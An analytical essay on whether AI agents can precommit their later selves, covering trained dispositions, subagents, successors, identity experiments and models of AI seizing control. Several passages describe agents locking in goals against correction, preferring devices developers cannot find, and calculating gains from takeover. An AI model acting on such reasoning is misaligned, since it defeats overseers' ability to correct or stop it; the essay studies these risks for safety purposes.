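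Most deployed models have no such access because developers freeze the weights after training, as Fan and colleagues note. Developers also guard the weights of their strongest models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants limits on using AI systems to develop more capable ones. Anyone with an open model's files can alter them, but the person running the model still decides whether the model itself can access them.

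Most agents, then, can't bind themselves this way, for the first of Miller and Yampolskiy's six reasons. Even a developer who agrees to change an agent's weights can change them again later.

### Why would such a lock also resist correction?

Suppose an agent has repaired its preferences and its developer then decides that the plan was a mistake. If the developer retrains the agent to drop the plan, its later self will quit, just as it would have after the reweighing it guarded against. The agent judges both changes by its present preferences, so its reason to prevent the reweighing is also a reason to prevent the retraining. Everitt and colleagues list this as one of the drawbacks of the realistic agent, which will resist if its designers gave it the wrong utility function and want to correct it.

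The repair gives the agent a reason to avoid being stopped. At time 3 of the three-step project, the unrepaired agent values continuing at −2, so it would welcome an order to stop. The repaired agent values continuing at +4, so it would give up anything worth less than 4 to avoid the order.

The lock can also prevent learning. Everitt and colleagues note that designers may want an agent's utility function to change as it learns what people value. A realistic agent would prefer to turn itself into one that no longer learns, because it judges the future by its current function. Tětek and colleagues assume that nobody can correct the agent, and they see their result as a reason for more research on how people could correct it. Outside correction could stop small errors from growing, so an agent that locks out its developer also loses protection against its own mistakes.

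A developer could instead train a model to finish its plans unless the people responsible for it tell it to stop. In one example from Kutasov and colleagues, a model trained on the advice conversations reasoned that it should accept a legitimate decision to retire it, even though this conflicted with its goal. But if the persistence carried over to an unfamiliar situation and the willingness to stop did not, the model would be harder to correct than it was before the training.

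### How does a change of motive do on the five tests?

| Binding | Change foreseen? | Independent enforcer? | Can the later self undo it? | Breach detectable? | Way out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten discount formula | Necessary, and the agent must act before its ranking reverses | None needed while the new motive lasts | Possibly, but it has no wish to | Yes, if someone can read the formula | Open to new facts, but the agent has a motive to resist correction |
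| Disposition trained into the weights | By whoever chooses the training examples | The developer holds the weights | Not normally, though an unfamiliar context may weaken it | Partly, through tests that may miss the hard case | The developer can retrain the model |
| Later self with less ability or information | Necessary, along with the situations it will meet | No, since it relies on the later self's deference | Yes, if it recovers what it lost | If someone compares its work with the plan | Poor, since it may not notice that the plan has failed |

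Rewriting the agent's formula comes closest to a perfect binding, because it deals with reweighing directly and still lets the agent drop a plan when the facts change. This only works if the agent has an explicit formula it can edit, which a language model lacks.

The version available now is a trained disposition, which is mainly the developer's tool. After training, the agent may keep a commitment without an enforcer. The binding is weaker for the agent because the developer can still retrain it, but people need that ability to undo the change. If the developer supports the plan, the main risk is that the disposition fails at a step that developers failed to reproduce in training.

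## Can subagents or a successor be made to carry the plan?

An agent that expects to abandon a plan could hand it to another agent that will finish it. Governments also have trouble keeping to their plans, and economists have long studied delegation as a remedy.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody live. If people believed the government would never pay for dams there, they would not build houses. But once houses exist, protecting them becomes the best policy. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for dams it never wanted.

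Inflation causes the same problem. In their model, inflation lowers unemployment only when it is higher than people expected. Suppose each point of surprise inflation is worth 4 units to the government, and inflation of x% does ½x² units of harm. Whatever people expect, the government gains by raising inflation until one more point would do 4 units of harm, which happens at 4%. People therefore expect 4%, so nobody is surprised, and the country suffers 8 units of harm with no fall in unemployment.

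This government does badly because other people predict what it will do later. It is not short-sighted, and its goals never change. But like an agent with present bias, it needs a way to stop its later self from choosing freely.

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) showed that a society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than it does. In the example above, a banker who weighs inflation four times as heavily as society does would stop at 1% inflation, and society's loss would be only half a unit. The banker's extra weight on inflation should be large but finite. Rogoff explains in *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems* that a banker who cared only about inflation would refuse to inflate even if the country needed the revenue to prepare for a war.

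### Which delegate would take the last step?

In the three-step project, with costs of 2, 2 and 12 and a reward of 20, an agent with β = ½ refuses the last step. The table shows what happens if someone else makes that decision.

| Who decides at time 3 | Value of taking the last step | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The original agent | −12 + ½ × 20 = −2 | Refuses |
| A subagent with the same bias | −12 + ½ × 20 = −2 | Refuses |
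| A subagent with no present bias | −12 + 20 = +8 | Accepts |
| A subagent with the same bias that receives 20 on completion | −12 + 20 = +8 | Accepts |

The biased subagent would accept any payment above 12 if it arrived at once. A payment one step later would have to exceed 24.

The money has to be available before time 3. If the original agent had to pay 12 at time 3 for a later reward, it would face the same −2 and refuse. It wouldn't pay in advance either, because at time 0 the payment counts in full and the plan is worth −12 + ½ × (20 − 2 − 2) = −4. It would need a budget that it cannot spend on anything else, such as computing time that a developer has reserved for the last step. Or it could sign an irrevocable order at time 0 to release the money at time 3.

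If every available subagent has the same bias, the agent could follow Rogoff and choose one that cares more about the project. A subagent with β = ½ that values the finished project at 40 instead of 20 will take the last step whenever it costs less than 20, as the earlier self would want. One that values it at 60 will take the step at any cost below 30. If the cost rose to 25, this second subagent would still finish the project, at a loss of 5 by the original valuation of 20.

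### What stops the agent from recalling its delegate?

If the original agent counts the subagent's costs as its own, it gains 2 at time 3 by cancelling the work. Delegation therefore fails unless something prevents the agent from cancelling. *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) makes this objection about governments, arguing that if nothing can fully bind a government, the problem applies to the government and its central bank together.

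Bilbiie (2006) reaches a similar conclusion with formal models. The government will later want to change the best contract for a central banker, and making changes costly solves this problem only if the government is infinitely averse to making them. Driffill and Rotondi, in *Delegation of Monetary Policy*, reply that the cost of replacing a banker lets more economies sustain zero inflation than could without delegation.

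For the three-step project, a finite penalty is enough, because the immediate fine of just over 2 that would deter the agent from quitting would also deter it from cancelling. A one-step delay before an order to cancel takes effect would work too. An order given at time 3 would come too late to stop the last step. An order given at time 2 would still work, but the last step is then in the future and worth ½ × (20 − 12) = +4, so the agent would have no reason to cancel.

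The delay has to last longer than the period the agent treats as the present, and it should not apply to the developer, who may need to stop the work at once. Kydland and Prescott suggest a similar delay for governments, in which new economic rules take effect only after two years, except in emergencies.

Rogoff also thinks delegation can help even when a legislature can revoke it, as long as revoking it takes time. But he points out that delaying procedures work only if somebody wants to use them. If every legislator wanted to overrule the bank, nobody would stall. An agent that needs the consent of several other instances before it can recall a subagent may have the same problem, because instances with the same weights may all want to abandon the plan. Code that imposes a fixed waiting period delays the recall even if every instance agrees to it.

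### Would a subagent from the same model be different enough?

Many subagents run on the same model as the agent that starts them, so they will share any reluctance to take the last step that comes from the model's weights. They may not share reluctance that comes from the agent's context, because they start with their own. In goal-drift experiments by Menon and colleagues, several models continued the bad conduct they found in an inherited transcript. A subagent given only a task description would not see the agent's transcript.

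A narrow task might also motivate a subagent as a payment would. A language model does not collect the project's reward, but a subagent assigned only the third step succeeds as soon as it completes that step. If it values success, it benefits immediately. This might fail if the subagent finds the step too burdensome, and no experiment has yet tested whether a subagent will complete a burdensome step that its parent refused.

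A different model is more likely to weigh present against future rewards differently, since the bias towards immediate rewards varied widely among the models Malberg and colleagues tested. An agent would have to know which model had the smaller bias on tasks like its own.

Ordinary subagents are also weak because the parent agent controls them. It can often stop a subagent, start another with easier instructions, or ignore the result. It may also judge the work badly. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) studied agents that improved their own strategies over several rounds and wrote the tests for them. Weaker agents often partly discovered a useful strategy and then spoiled it, but kept easy tests. Stronger agents were more stable, but could still misjudge how a strategy would do under changed conditions.

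Making the tests steadily stricter did not reliably solve the problem. The study concludes that reliable improvement needs an outside signal that the agent cannot write, see or directly optimise. The study looked at agents checking themselves, not parents checking subagents. But as with reviews inside a scaffold, the test that releases a subagent's payment or ends its task should not depend on the same model.

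### Why is it hard to trust a more capable successor?

A successor may outlast the original agent by a long time, so the original agent has to settle the terms in advance. It decides what the successor will be like but cannot predict its choices, because the successor is much more intelligent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this problem "robust delegation".

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a mathematical version of this problem. They modeled "tiling agents", whose important properties repeat from one generation to the next like tiles on a floor. Each agent acts only if it can prove that the action serves its goal, so before it activates a successor that follows the same rule, it must prove that the successor's actions will serve that goal too.

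An agent cannot check every action its successor will take, so it has to show in general that the successor will act only on proofs and that whatever the successor proves will be true. If both use the same system of logic, showing the second requires the agent to prove that its own system never proves anything false. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules this out.

Call the system T, and let X be any statement, such as "2 + 2 = 5". Suppose T can prove that if T proves X, then X is true.

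1. Logicians can construct a sentence L that refers to itself and means "If T proves L, then X is true".
2. If T proved L, it could also prove that it had done so. The two results together would give X. A proof of L would therefore lead to a proof of X, and T can prove this fact about itself.
3. By assumption, T also proves that X is true if T proves X. Combined with step 2, this gives "If T proves L, then X is true", which is L.
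4. T has now proved L, so by step 2 it also proves X.

A formal system that could prove all its own proofs sound would therefore prove everything, including that 2 + 2 = 5. An agent can safely vouch for a successor that uses a weaker system, but each generation then has to reason with less power than the one before, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

Yudkowsky explains in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* that the purpose of studying proof was to avoid a separate risk of catastrophic failure at every self-modification, because such risks accumulate. He was not trying to achieve absolute safety. If each handover had an independent 1% chance of losing a plan, the plan would have about a 75% chance of surviving 28 handovers and a 37% chance of surviving 100.

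### Ways around the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two constructions in which each agent in an endless sequence can justify activating the next, without any agent's reasoning power falling below a set level. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) calls these constructions clever but nonstandard. It suggests letting the second agent think but not act on its own, which might mean limiting which parts of its code it can rewrite. This makes the successor easier to trust, but if it cannot act, someone else would need to carry out the plan.

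Other researchers changed the logic the agent reasons with. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can reason about itself, and presents two that avoid this. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) instead requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period, which may be enough for a plan with a fixed end.

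Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, which offers another way around the problem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this observation. It defines trust as not wanting to modify the other agent when given the chance, and goes on to study "updateless" agents, which choose whatever they would have wanted to commit to in advance.

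Suppose a perfect predictor flips a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, the expected value of being willing to pay is ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. After seeing heads, an ordinary agent refuses because paying can only lose it money, while an updateless agent pays, as if it had bound itself beforehand.

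Demski and colleagues prove that an updateless agent choosing its whole policy at once has no reason to modify itself, as long as its rewards depend only on what it does and not on how it thinks. But a powerful agent could not realistically plan every choice in one calculation. If it makes each choice separately, its instances can fail to coordinate. In one example, an agent chooses between a green and a red button twice. Its memory is erased between turns, but it knows which turn it is on. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to choose red on the other turn, it chooses red on this one too, so it can end up with $5 instead of $10.

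Their proof for such agents assumes that this kind of failure doesn't happen, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". Their agents also keep one utility function throughout. An agent would take the last step of the three-step project if it judged that step by its values at time 0, but an agent that reweighs uses its values at time 3.

Checking a successor's design is difficult even without Löb's theorem. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies limits on verifying a proposed modification before accepting it, using programs whose behaviour depends on their own descriptions. A language model could still rely on a successor despite these results, since it does not wait for proofs before acting, but its confidence in the successor would have to rest on tests and experience.

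### What did models do when they could shape a successor?

Hao and Ho (2026) found in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* that a model's choices about its successor depend partly on what it takes "I" to mean. They trained five open models (gpt-oss-120b, Muse-Glimmer-30B, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B-it) to adopt each of five answers, making 25 variants.

| Variant | What "I" refers to | When "I" ends |
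|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact trained parameters | When no copy of them exists |
| Instance | One running process and its context | When that process ends |
| Family | The whole model series, including successors | When the series has no members left |
| Goal | The objective, whatever it is | When no system pursues it |
| Preference | The model's stable preferences | When nothing has them |

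Each variant learned from 1,200 short question-and-answer pairs about identity. Another model checked that no answer expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgement.

In the first test, a model that checks records had to approve or reject a change that would end one of these five things. The old and new arrangements worked equally well, and the operator left the decision to the model. The table averages the rejection rates that Hao and Ho list for each model.

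| Proposed change | Original models | Variant that identifies with what would end | Average of the other four variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the weights and delete every copy | 53% | 71% | 24% |
| End the running process | 29% | 62% | 7% |
| Delete the rest of the model series | 39% | 82% | 58% |
| Replace the goal | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| Replace the preferences | 97% | 91% | 67% |

Hao and Ho report larger effects for most variants. They put the increases over the original models at 45 percentage points for Weights, 52 for Instance, 27 for Family, 8 for Goal and 24 for Preference. Those figures do not match the rates they report for individual models, and are much closer to the gaps between each variant and the other four. Only the Weights, Instance and Family variants were clearly more protective than the original models. The Goal result is uncertain because the original gpt-oss gave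 a decision in only 9 of 64 trials. Without that model, the rate rises from 64% to 79%.

The training did not make the models resist change in general. The Family variants declined to have their weights deleted only 5% of the time, compared with 53% for the original models. The Instance variants were an exception and opposed most of the changes.

In a second test, the models chose which three of six things to carry over to a new deployment. The Weights variants put the exact weights first in 90% of answers, up from 5%, and the Goal variants put the objective first in 77%, up from 59%. The Preference variants' answers hardly changed. The Family variants gave low priority to an archive of old versions, but when the researchers reworded that option to include planned successors, these variants put it first in 63% of answers, compared with 8% for the original models.

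The next tests concerned copies and replacements.

| Model | Regards an identical copy as itself | Accepts replacement by an identical copy | Accepts replacement by an unrelated model | Approves an extra copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Preference | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |
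| Instance | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |

Most variants that could regard a copy as themselves became easier to replace with a copy and harder to replace with a stranger. They also more often approved extra copies that served no purpose, though this effect did not appear in every model. The original Gemma approved a copy of itself 69% of the time, but its trained variants did so only 3% to 12%.

Hao and Ho then asked each model to imagine it was building a more capable successor and would retire once the successor was running. The model could train the successor to see itself as the model's continuation, to put the model's instructions above the operator's, or to take instructions from the operator. In a separate scenario, the model could increase the share of the successor's training examples that taught one view of identity.

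| Model | Continuation | Old model's instructions first | Operator's instructions | Increases the share for its own view of identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4% | 0% | 96% | Not applicable |
| Weights | 11% | 4% | 85% | 77% |
| Family | 48% | 8% | 43% | 88% |
| Goal | 44% | 10% | 46% | 77% |
| Preference | 43% | 17% | 41% | 67% |
| Instance | 10% | 4% | 86% | 69% |

In the scenario, the operator asked for a successor but gave no instruction about whether to choose a continuation, though Hao and Ho describe that choice as going against the operator's instruction. Only the option that ranked the old model above the operator clearly reduced human control, and the Preference variants chose it most often, at 17%.

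A final scenario tested whether the models wanted the successor to carry what they identified with or only to share their view of identity. The Family, Goal and Preference variants kept their own series, goal or preferences in 94% to 98% of answers and almost never chose to pass on only the view. Hao and Ho conclude that the models were trying to continue themselves.

That conclusion goes too far. The original models also kept their current preferences in 98% of answers. Three of the models configured a successor for an unrelated deployment, and their variants mostly preserved that deployment's features as well. The Goal variants kept the existing goal 93% of the time for the unrelated deployment and 97% of the time for their own. The figures were 80% and 93% for the Family variants, and 87% and 94% for the Preference variants. Most of the effect therefore looks like a general preference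 for keeping things as they are.

The forced-choice format also limits what these experiments can show. Each model answered a single hypothetical question by choosing from a fixed list, with no tools, and did not have to build anything or give anything up. A model that had just learned one account of identity may also have picked the matching option because it seemed correct. This would explain why the Instance variants promoted their own view even though no successor could be the same running process. The researchers trained each variant only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between training runs.

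The Goal variants are the most relevant to a long plan. They readily accepted a replacement with the same goal and nearly always passed the goal on. But the experiments never ran a successor, so they don't show whether one would take a burdensome step because it was in its predecessor's plan.

### Subagents and successors on the five tests

| Binding | Change foreseen? | Independent enforcer? | Can the later self undo it? | Breach detectable? | Way out? |
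|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent from the same model | Needed to choose which step to hand over | No, if the bias is in the weights | Often, by stopping the subagent or ignoring its work | Yes, if an outside test checks the work | Open, but the parent can use it as an excuse |
| Subagent with a smaller bias or immediate payment, and delayed recall | Needed, along with the delegate's own bias | Largely | Not in time to avoid the step | Yes, if an outside test checks the work | The developer can stop it at once |
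| Successor | Needed, but the successor may weigh costs in a new way | Partly, since it has different weights but nobody holds it to the plan | Yes, the successor can drop the plan | By the developer, if the plan is on record | The developer can change the task or the model |

Delegating to a subagent is a good way to bind an agent to one difficult step near the end of a plan. The agent can hand over that step while it still favours the plan, and a delay of a single step may be enough to prevent a recall. If the subagent is reliable, this could clear the 75% threshold for the project with costs of 2, 2 and 12. An ordinary subagent offers no such assurance because the parent can stop it at any moment.

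The original agent has usually retired by the time its successor reaches the difficult step, so recall is not the main danger, but nobody on the original agent's side is left to enforce the plan. The original agent would have to influence the successor's training, which the developer normally decides. A developer that wants the plan finished can give it to the successor as an ordinary task, with fresh instructions and checks. If the developer no longer wants it finished, a successor that continued because its predecessor wanted it to would be a failure of human control.

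## Would binding make long plans for power worth starting?

Money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, so an AI system might seek them whatever else it wanted. Omohundro argued this in 2008, and *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) named it the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, such as survival, because these would help with so many final goals. Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drives" because an agent can pursue such aims without any urge to, just as people file tax returns simply to avoid trouble.

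A plan for power may require a long wait. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an AI that could give itself the highest possible reward forever by tampering with its own reward signal. People would shut it down if they noticed, so it would first need a workable plan for taking over. Until then it would have to hide its aims and gather power. An agent that reweighs drawbacks as they come near might give up the plan during the wait.

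### What the formal arguments assume about time

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe of separate regions, where an agent's actions can use up or produce resources. Extra resources never hurt the agent, because it can leave them unused. A "cheap lunch" is a plan that needs resources at first but later replaces them, such as building solar panels. A cheap lunch that uses only spare resources never worsens the agent's result if it takes place in a region the agent doesn't care about.

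This agent chooses its whole sequence of actions at the start, so it can't change its mind later. It values only the final state of the universe, so a temporary shortage of energy doesn't matter to it. Suppose instead that it values energy at every step, and that building panels uses 3 units of energy now and returns 1 unit in each of the next five periods. The net gain is 2 units, but an agent that weights future energy half as much as present energy (β = ½) values the panels at −3 + 2.5 = −0.5 and does not build them.

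The comparison also shows that reweighing has no effect on an agent that cares only about the state of the world on one distant date. Such an agent gives up nothing it values along the way, and it discounts every option by the same factor, so its ranking of them never changes. Reweighing can block a plan for power only if the agent also wants things it must give up to follow the plan.

Other critics argue that an agent won't necessarily seek power just because power would be useful. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, notes that a billion dollars would help him, but he won't try to earn it because he values the time more. An AI that wants only to deliver a quart of milk quickly would be irrational to stop and gather resources. When Gallow assumes that an agent's desires are random, he finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, that allow more choices later, and, in many decisions,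 that preserve its present desires, but no general bias towards survival or resources.

Gallow also considers an agent that can bind its later self, as Ulysses did. Such an agent behaves exactly like a resolute one, because it can compare complete plans and carry out the best. Binding therefore lets an agent carry out long plans, but does not favour plans that aim at power. If the bindings are unreliable, the bias against leaving things to chance should count against a long plan, because such a plan can fail at many points.

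Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says an argument for catastrophe has to show that many agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he thinks the leading arguments fail to show this. An agent could find power useful without going that far, just as Thorstad has uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. One of the leading arguments rests on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which implies that, for most goals, an agent does better by keeping its options open and therefore avoiding shutdown. They conjectured that such agents would also gather resources at others' expense, but only when the discount factor γ is close to 1.

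Turner's theorem also assumes that the discount factor γ stays constant. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) explains that a fixed rule that depends only on the current state cannot capture the preference reversals that other kinds of discounting produce. The theorem therefore does not cover an agent that abandons its plans.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) partly defends the convergence thesis. Tarsney defines power as the range of outcomes, or chances of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one path offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to take it. He thinks near-absolute power would tempt most agents unless they already had very good prospects or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. He expects the thesis to predict much less in a world of many competing powers.

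Tarsney assumes that an agent is certain its values will not change. Without that assumption, extra options can do harm. Miller and Yampolskiy's agent, for example, would do better, by the standard it holds on Monday, if it could not take the 16 units on Tuesday. An agent like this may need to bind its later choices before more power is worth having.

### How reweighing could block the plan

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, provides a model to which present bias can be added. An AI earns r at every step, and people shut it down with probability p per step. It can instead pay a cost C once, lose that step's earnings, and end the risk of shutdown for good. Saklakov assumes that this always succeeds. The two options are worth:

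never seizing control: r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

seizing control now: −C + γr / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.99 and p is 1%, these come to about 50r and 99r − C, so the AI gains from seizing control whenever C is below about 49r. If γ is 0.9, it would not gain even if C were zero. An AI would also not gain if it counted harm to people as part of C and gave that harm enough weight.

Now suppose C is 30r and the AI has a present bias of β = ½ on top of γ = 0.99.

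| Agent and choice | Gain compared with never seizing control |
|---|---|
| No present bias, acts now | +18.7r |
| β = ½, acts now | −6.1r |
| β = ½, certain to act at the next step | +9.2r |

The biased AI wants its next self to make the sacrifice, but at the next step it wants to leave it to a later self. A naive agent will keep intending to act and never do it, and a sophisticated one will foresee that it never will. This is the argument that reweighing blocks plans for power.

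The obvious reply is that a sophisticated agent would precommit. In this example it would give up as much as 9.2r for a perfect binding. The reply works only if four things are true:

- The agent foresees how it will reweigh.
- It cares enough about the plan now to pay for a device.
- The device holds.
- It still wants to continue at every step that no device covers.

### Would the agent see the change coming?

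The agent has to know roughly how strong its bias is. With C at 30r, an AI that believes its β will be above about 0.62 at the next step expects to act without help, so it sees no need for a device and, if its β is really ½, never acts. Existing measurements of models' patience differ so much that an agent could easily misjudge its own bias by this much.

An agent that reasons well about means still needs a precommitment device. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that abandoning a goal is not a failure to take a necessary means to any goal the agent has. If they are right, a very intelligent later self could give up the plan without making any error.

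Still, a more capable agent would probably find foresight the easiest condition to meet, because it could study records of earlier instances and see where they stopped.

### A weak motive buys little

How much an agent values a plan limits what it will give up to protect it. The three-step project, with costs of 2, 2 and 12, shows this when the reward varies and β stays at ½.

| Reward | Steps at which the agent would quit | Most it would pay at time 0 for perfect bindings on those steps |
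|---|---|---|
| 17 | First and third | 0.5 in total |
| 20 | Third | 2 |
| 25 | None | 0 |

With a reward of 17, the agent refuses the first step even when it knows a binding will make it take the third. It therefore needs two bindings, but if each lowers the plan's value to the agent by 0.3, the two together make that value negative. With a reward of 25, the agent finishes the plan without any binding. So binding changes the outcome only for plans in a middle range, where the reward is too small for the agent to finish unbound but large enough to outweigh the value lost to binding.

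The prospect of near-absolute power might lie above that range. Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay on when an AI would seek power, lists other things the AI would weigh: how much it dislikes what it would have to do, how much it fears failure, and how content it is with its best alternative. He compares the AI to an employee with a 50% chance of successfully stealing $10 million. If she succeeds, she has to leave her normal life and go on the run. Her dislike of lying, her fear of prison and her enjoyment of her job may also help outweigh the money.

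Carlsmith notes that if an AI could take over very easily and by many routes, even a slight preference for doing so could be enough to make it try. It would have little to fear from failure and could choose a route it didn't mind. But such a plan would have few early downsides, so reweighing it would hardly hinder the AI, which would not need to bind itself. Present bias offers the most protection when seizing power is slow and has large downsides, and the AI is only mildly interested.

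There is a little evidence about existing models' interest in power. *Utility Engineering* compared models' stated preferences with different kinds of power and reported a moderate match with non-coercive personal power and a declining match with coercive power. These preferences are answers to questions, so they are weak evidence of what a model would do with a real opportunity.

An agent can also put off binding itself. Suppose a perfect device for the project with a reward of 20 costs 1.2. Buying it at time 0 leaves the plan worth 2 − 1.2 = 0.8. At time 0, the agent prefers to wait and buy it at time 1, because it counts a later price at half, which leaves 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. But at time 1 the plan is worth only 1, less than the full price, so the agent refuses to pay. The agent expected to balk at the expensive last step but failed to foresee that it would balk at paying for the device too.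 The same weakness may help explain why so few people pay for commitments.

### When several bindings must all hold

If a plan has n steps at which the agent would rather quit, and the binding at each step holds independently with probability q, the chance that all of them hold is qⁿ.

| Chance that each binding holds (q) | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
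| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

If a plan depends on ten bindings that each hold 90% of the time, at least one will probably fail. To give the whole plan a 75% chance of success, each binding would have to hold about 97% of the time.

One difficult step can also depend on several parts. To delegate the last step of the three-step project, an agent needs a reserved budget, a delay on recalling the subagent and a subagent that does the work. If each is 90% reliable, all three work only 73% of the time. The project requires 75%, so the agent refuses at the first step, which no device covers.

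Present bias by itself, however, rarely creates many points at which an agent would quit. With β = ½, it wants to quit only when the next step costs more than the surplus, which is the reward minus all the costs still to come. Paying that cost therefore more than doubles the surplus, and after the last step the surplus equals the whole reward. A plan with one reward at the end and n such steps must satisfy:

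reward > 2ⁿ × net gain from the whole plan

A plan can have ten quitting points only if its reward is more than 1,024 times its net gain, so carrying it out must use up over 99.9% of the reward. Few plans have so small a margin, and an agent would have almost no reason to set up ten devices to complete one that did.

The qⁿ calculation matters more when the bias is severe. Each quitting point multiplies the required ratio of reward to net gain by 1/(1 − β). If β is 0.1, ten quitting points require a reward only about 2.9 times the net gain. Many ordinary plans would meet that condition. The calculation also matters when the agent can delay without quitting. Even a mildly biased agent may want to postpone every burdensome step, so each one may need its own deadline.

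The bindings may not be independent either. If a single piece of locked code enforces all ten steps, it may work every time or not at all, in which case the chance that all ten hold is close to 0.9 instead of 0.35. One success can also make the next less likely, for example if ten deposits draw on the same budget or if the agent learns from each check how to get around the next. If each binding holds 90% of the time overall, the chance that all ten hold could in principle be anything from 0 to 0.9.

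### What if the device is almost free?

A device that took no effort or resources to use and always held would defeat the argument from reweighing. An agent with even a slight positive interest in a plan would use it, and the project with a reward of 17 would go ahead. Postponement would also matter less, because the agent would have almost no burden to put off.

This case is more plausible for software agents than for people. An agent can write a note or schedule a task with very little effort, and one rule can cover every step of a plan. An agent can also combine weak devices. If three independent devices bind the same step and each has an even chance of holding, there is a 7 in 8 chance that at least one holds. But three notes to instances of the same model would probably fail together.

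Most devices that take little effort to set up leave the later self free to quit, while the stronger ones usually depend on parts of the system that the developer controls. These limits are a better obstacle to long plans for power than the effort a device takes, which is a poor thing to rely on for safety.

### What changes when developers can inspect the device?

A binding has to exist before the step it covers, so it can reveal a plan early. In the example based on Saklakov's model, suppose arranging the binding adds a risk that people notice it and shut the AI down before it acts. Even if the binding always holds and has no other drawbacks, the AI gains from it only if that added risk is below about 27%.

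Developers can also remove a device without stopping the agent. If they have a probability s of finding and disabling it before the difficult step, the device holds with probability q(1 − s). Even a perfect device (q = 1) is then too unreliable for the three-step project if s is above one in four. An agent that expected this would prefer a device its developer could not find or change. An agent that locks in its own goals has the same motive to resist correction, so developers have good reason to keep control of scaffolds, weights and reserved budgets.

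Inspection should cover what an AI could commit itself to, as well as what it would do now. Saklakov proves that people and an AI can coexist stably in his model only if the AI would lose by seizing control. The AI with β = ½ seems to meet this condition, because it would lose 6.1r by acting immediately. But if it could perfectly bind its next step, it would stand to gain 9.2r, so a test of its immediate choices would miss the danger.

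Developers may also remove the obstacle themselves. One of Carlsmith's conditions for dangerous power-seeking is that an AI carries out the plans it chooses instead of abandoning them. He points out that companies already want this ability, because an agent that drops a week-long project halfway is not much use. Training that makes agents more persistent at ordinary work could weaken present bias in general, and then a plan for power would need no precommitment device. Short-sightedness therefore protects against such plans only temporarily, at best.

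### Binding an agent to honesty, a task or oversight

The same devices can serve purposes that people share. Bostrom suggests that an agent might make keeping its earlier commitments a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they could trust it to keep a bargain. A developer could support such a binding with locked code, outside checks and suitable training. An agent planning against its developer would have to do without that help or get it by deception.

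An agent that must report on its own work can easily promise at the start to disclose every failed test, because it has nothing to hide yet. Once the work is done, it might lose the user's approval by reporting honestly. If the scaffold attaches the test results to the report automatically, the agent can't leave them out. A scaffold's completion checks can similarly keep an agent working on a user's long task, while leaving the user free to cancel it.

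Getting an agent to accept oversight also becomes harder as its plan advances. In the project with costs of 12, 2 and 2, an agent with β = ½ values continuing at +2 at time 0, so it would give up at most 2 to avoid an order to stop. By the last step, at time 3, the largest cost is behind it, and it values continuing at +8 and would give up as much as 8. Developers therefore have good reason to set up the means of stopping an agent before it begins, and to keep them where the agent cannot change them.
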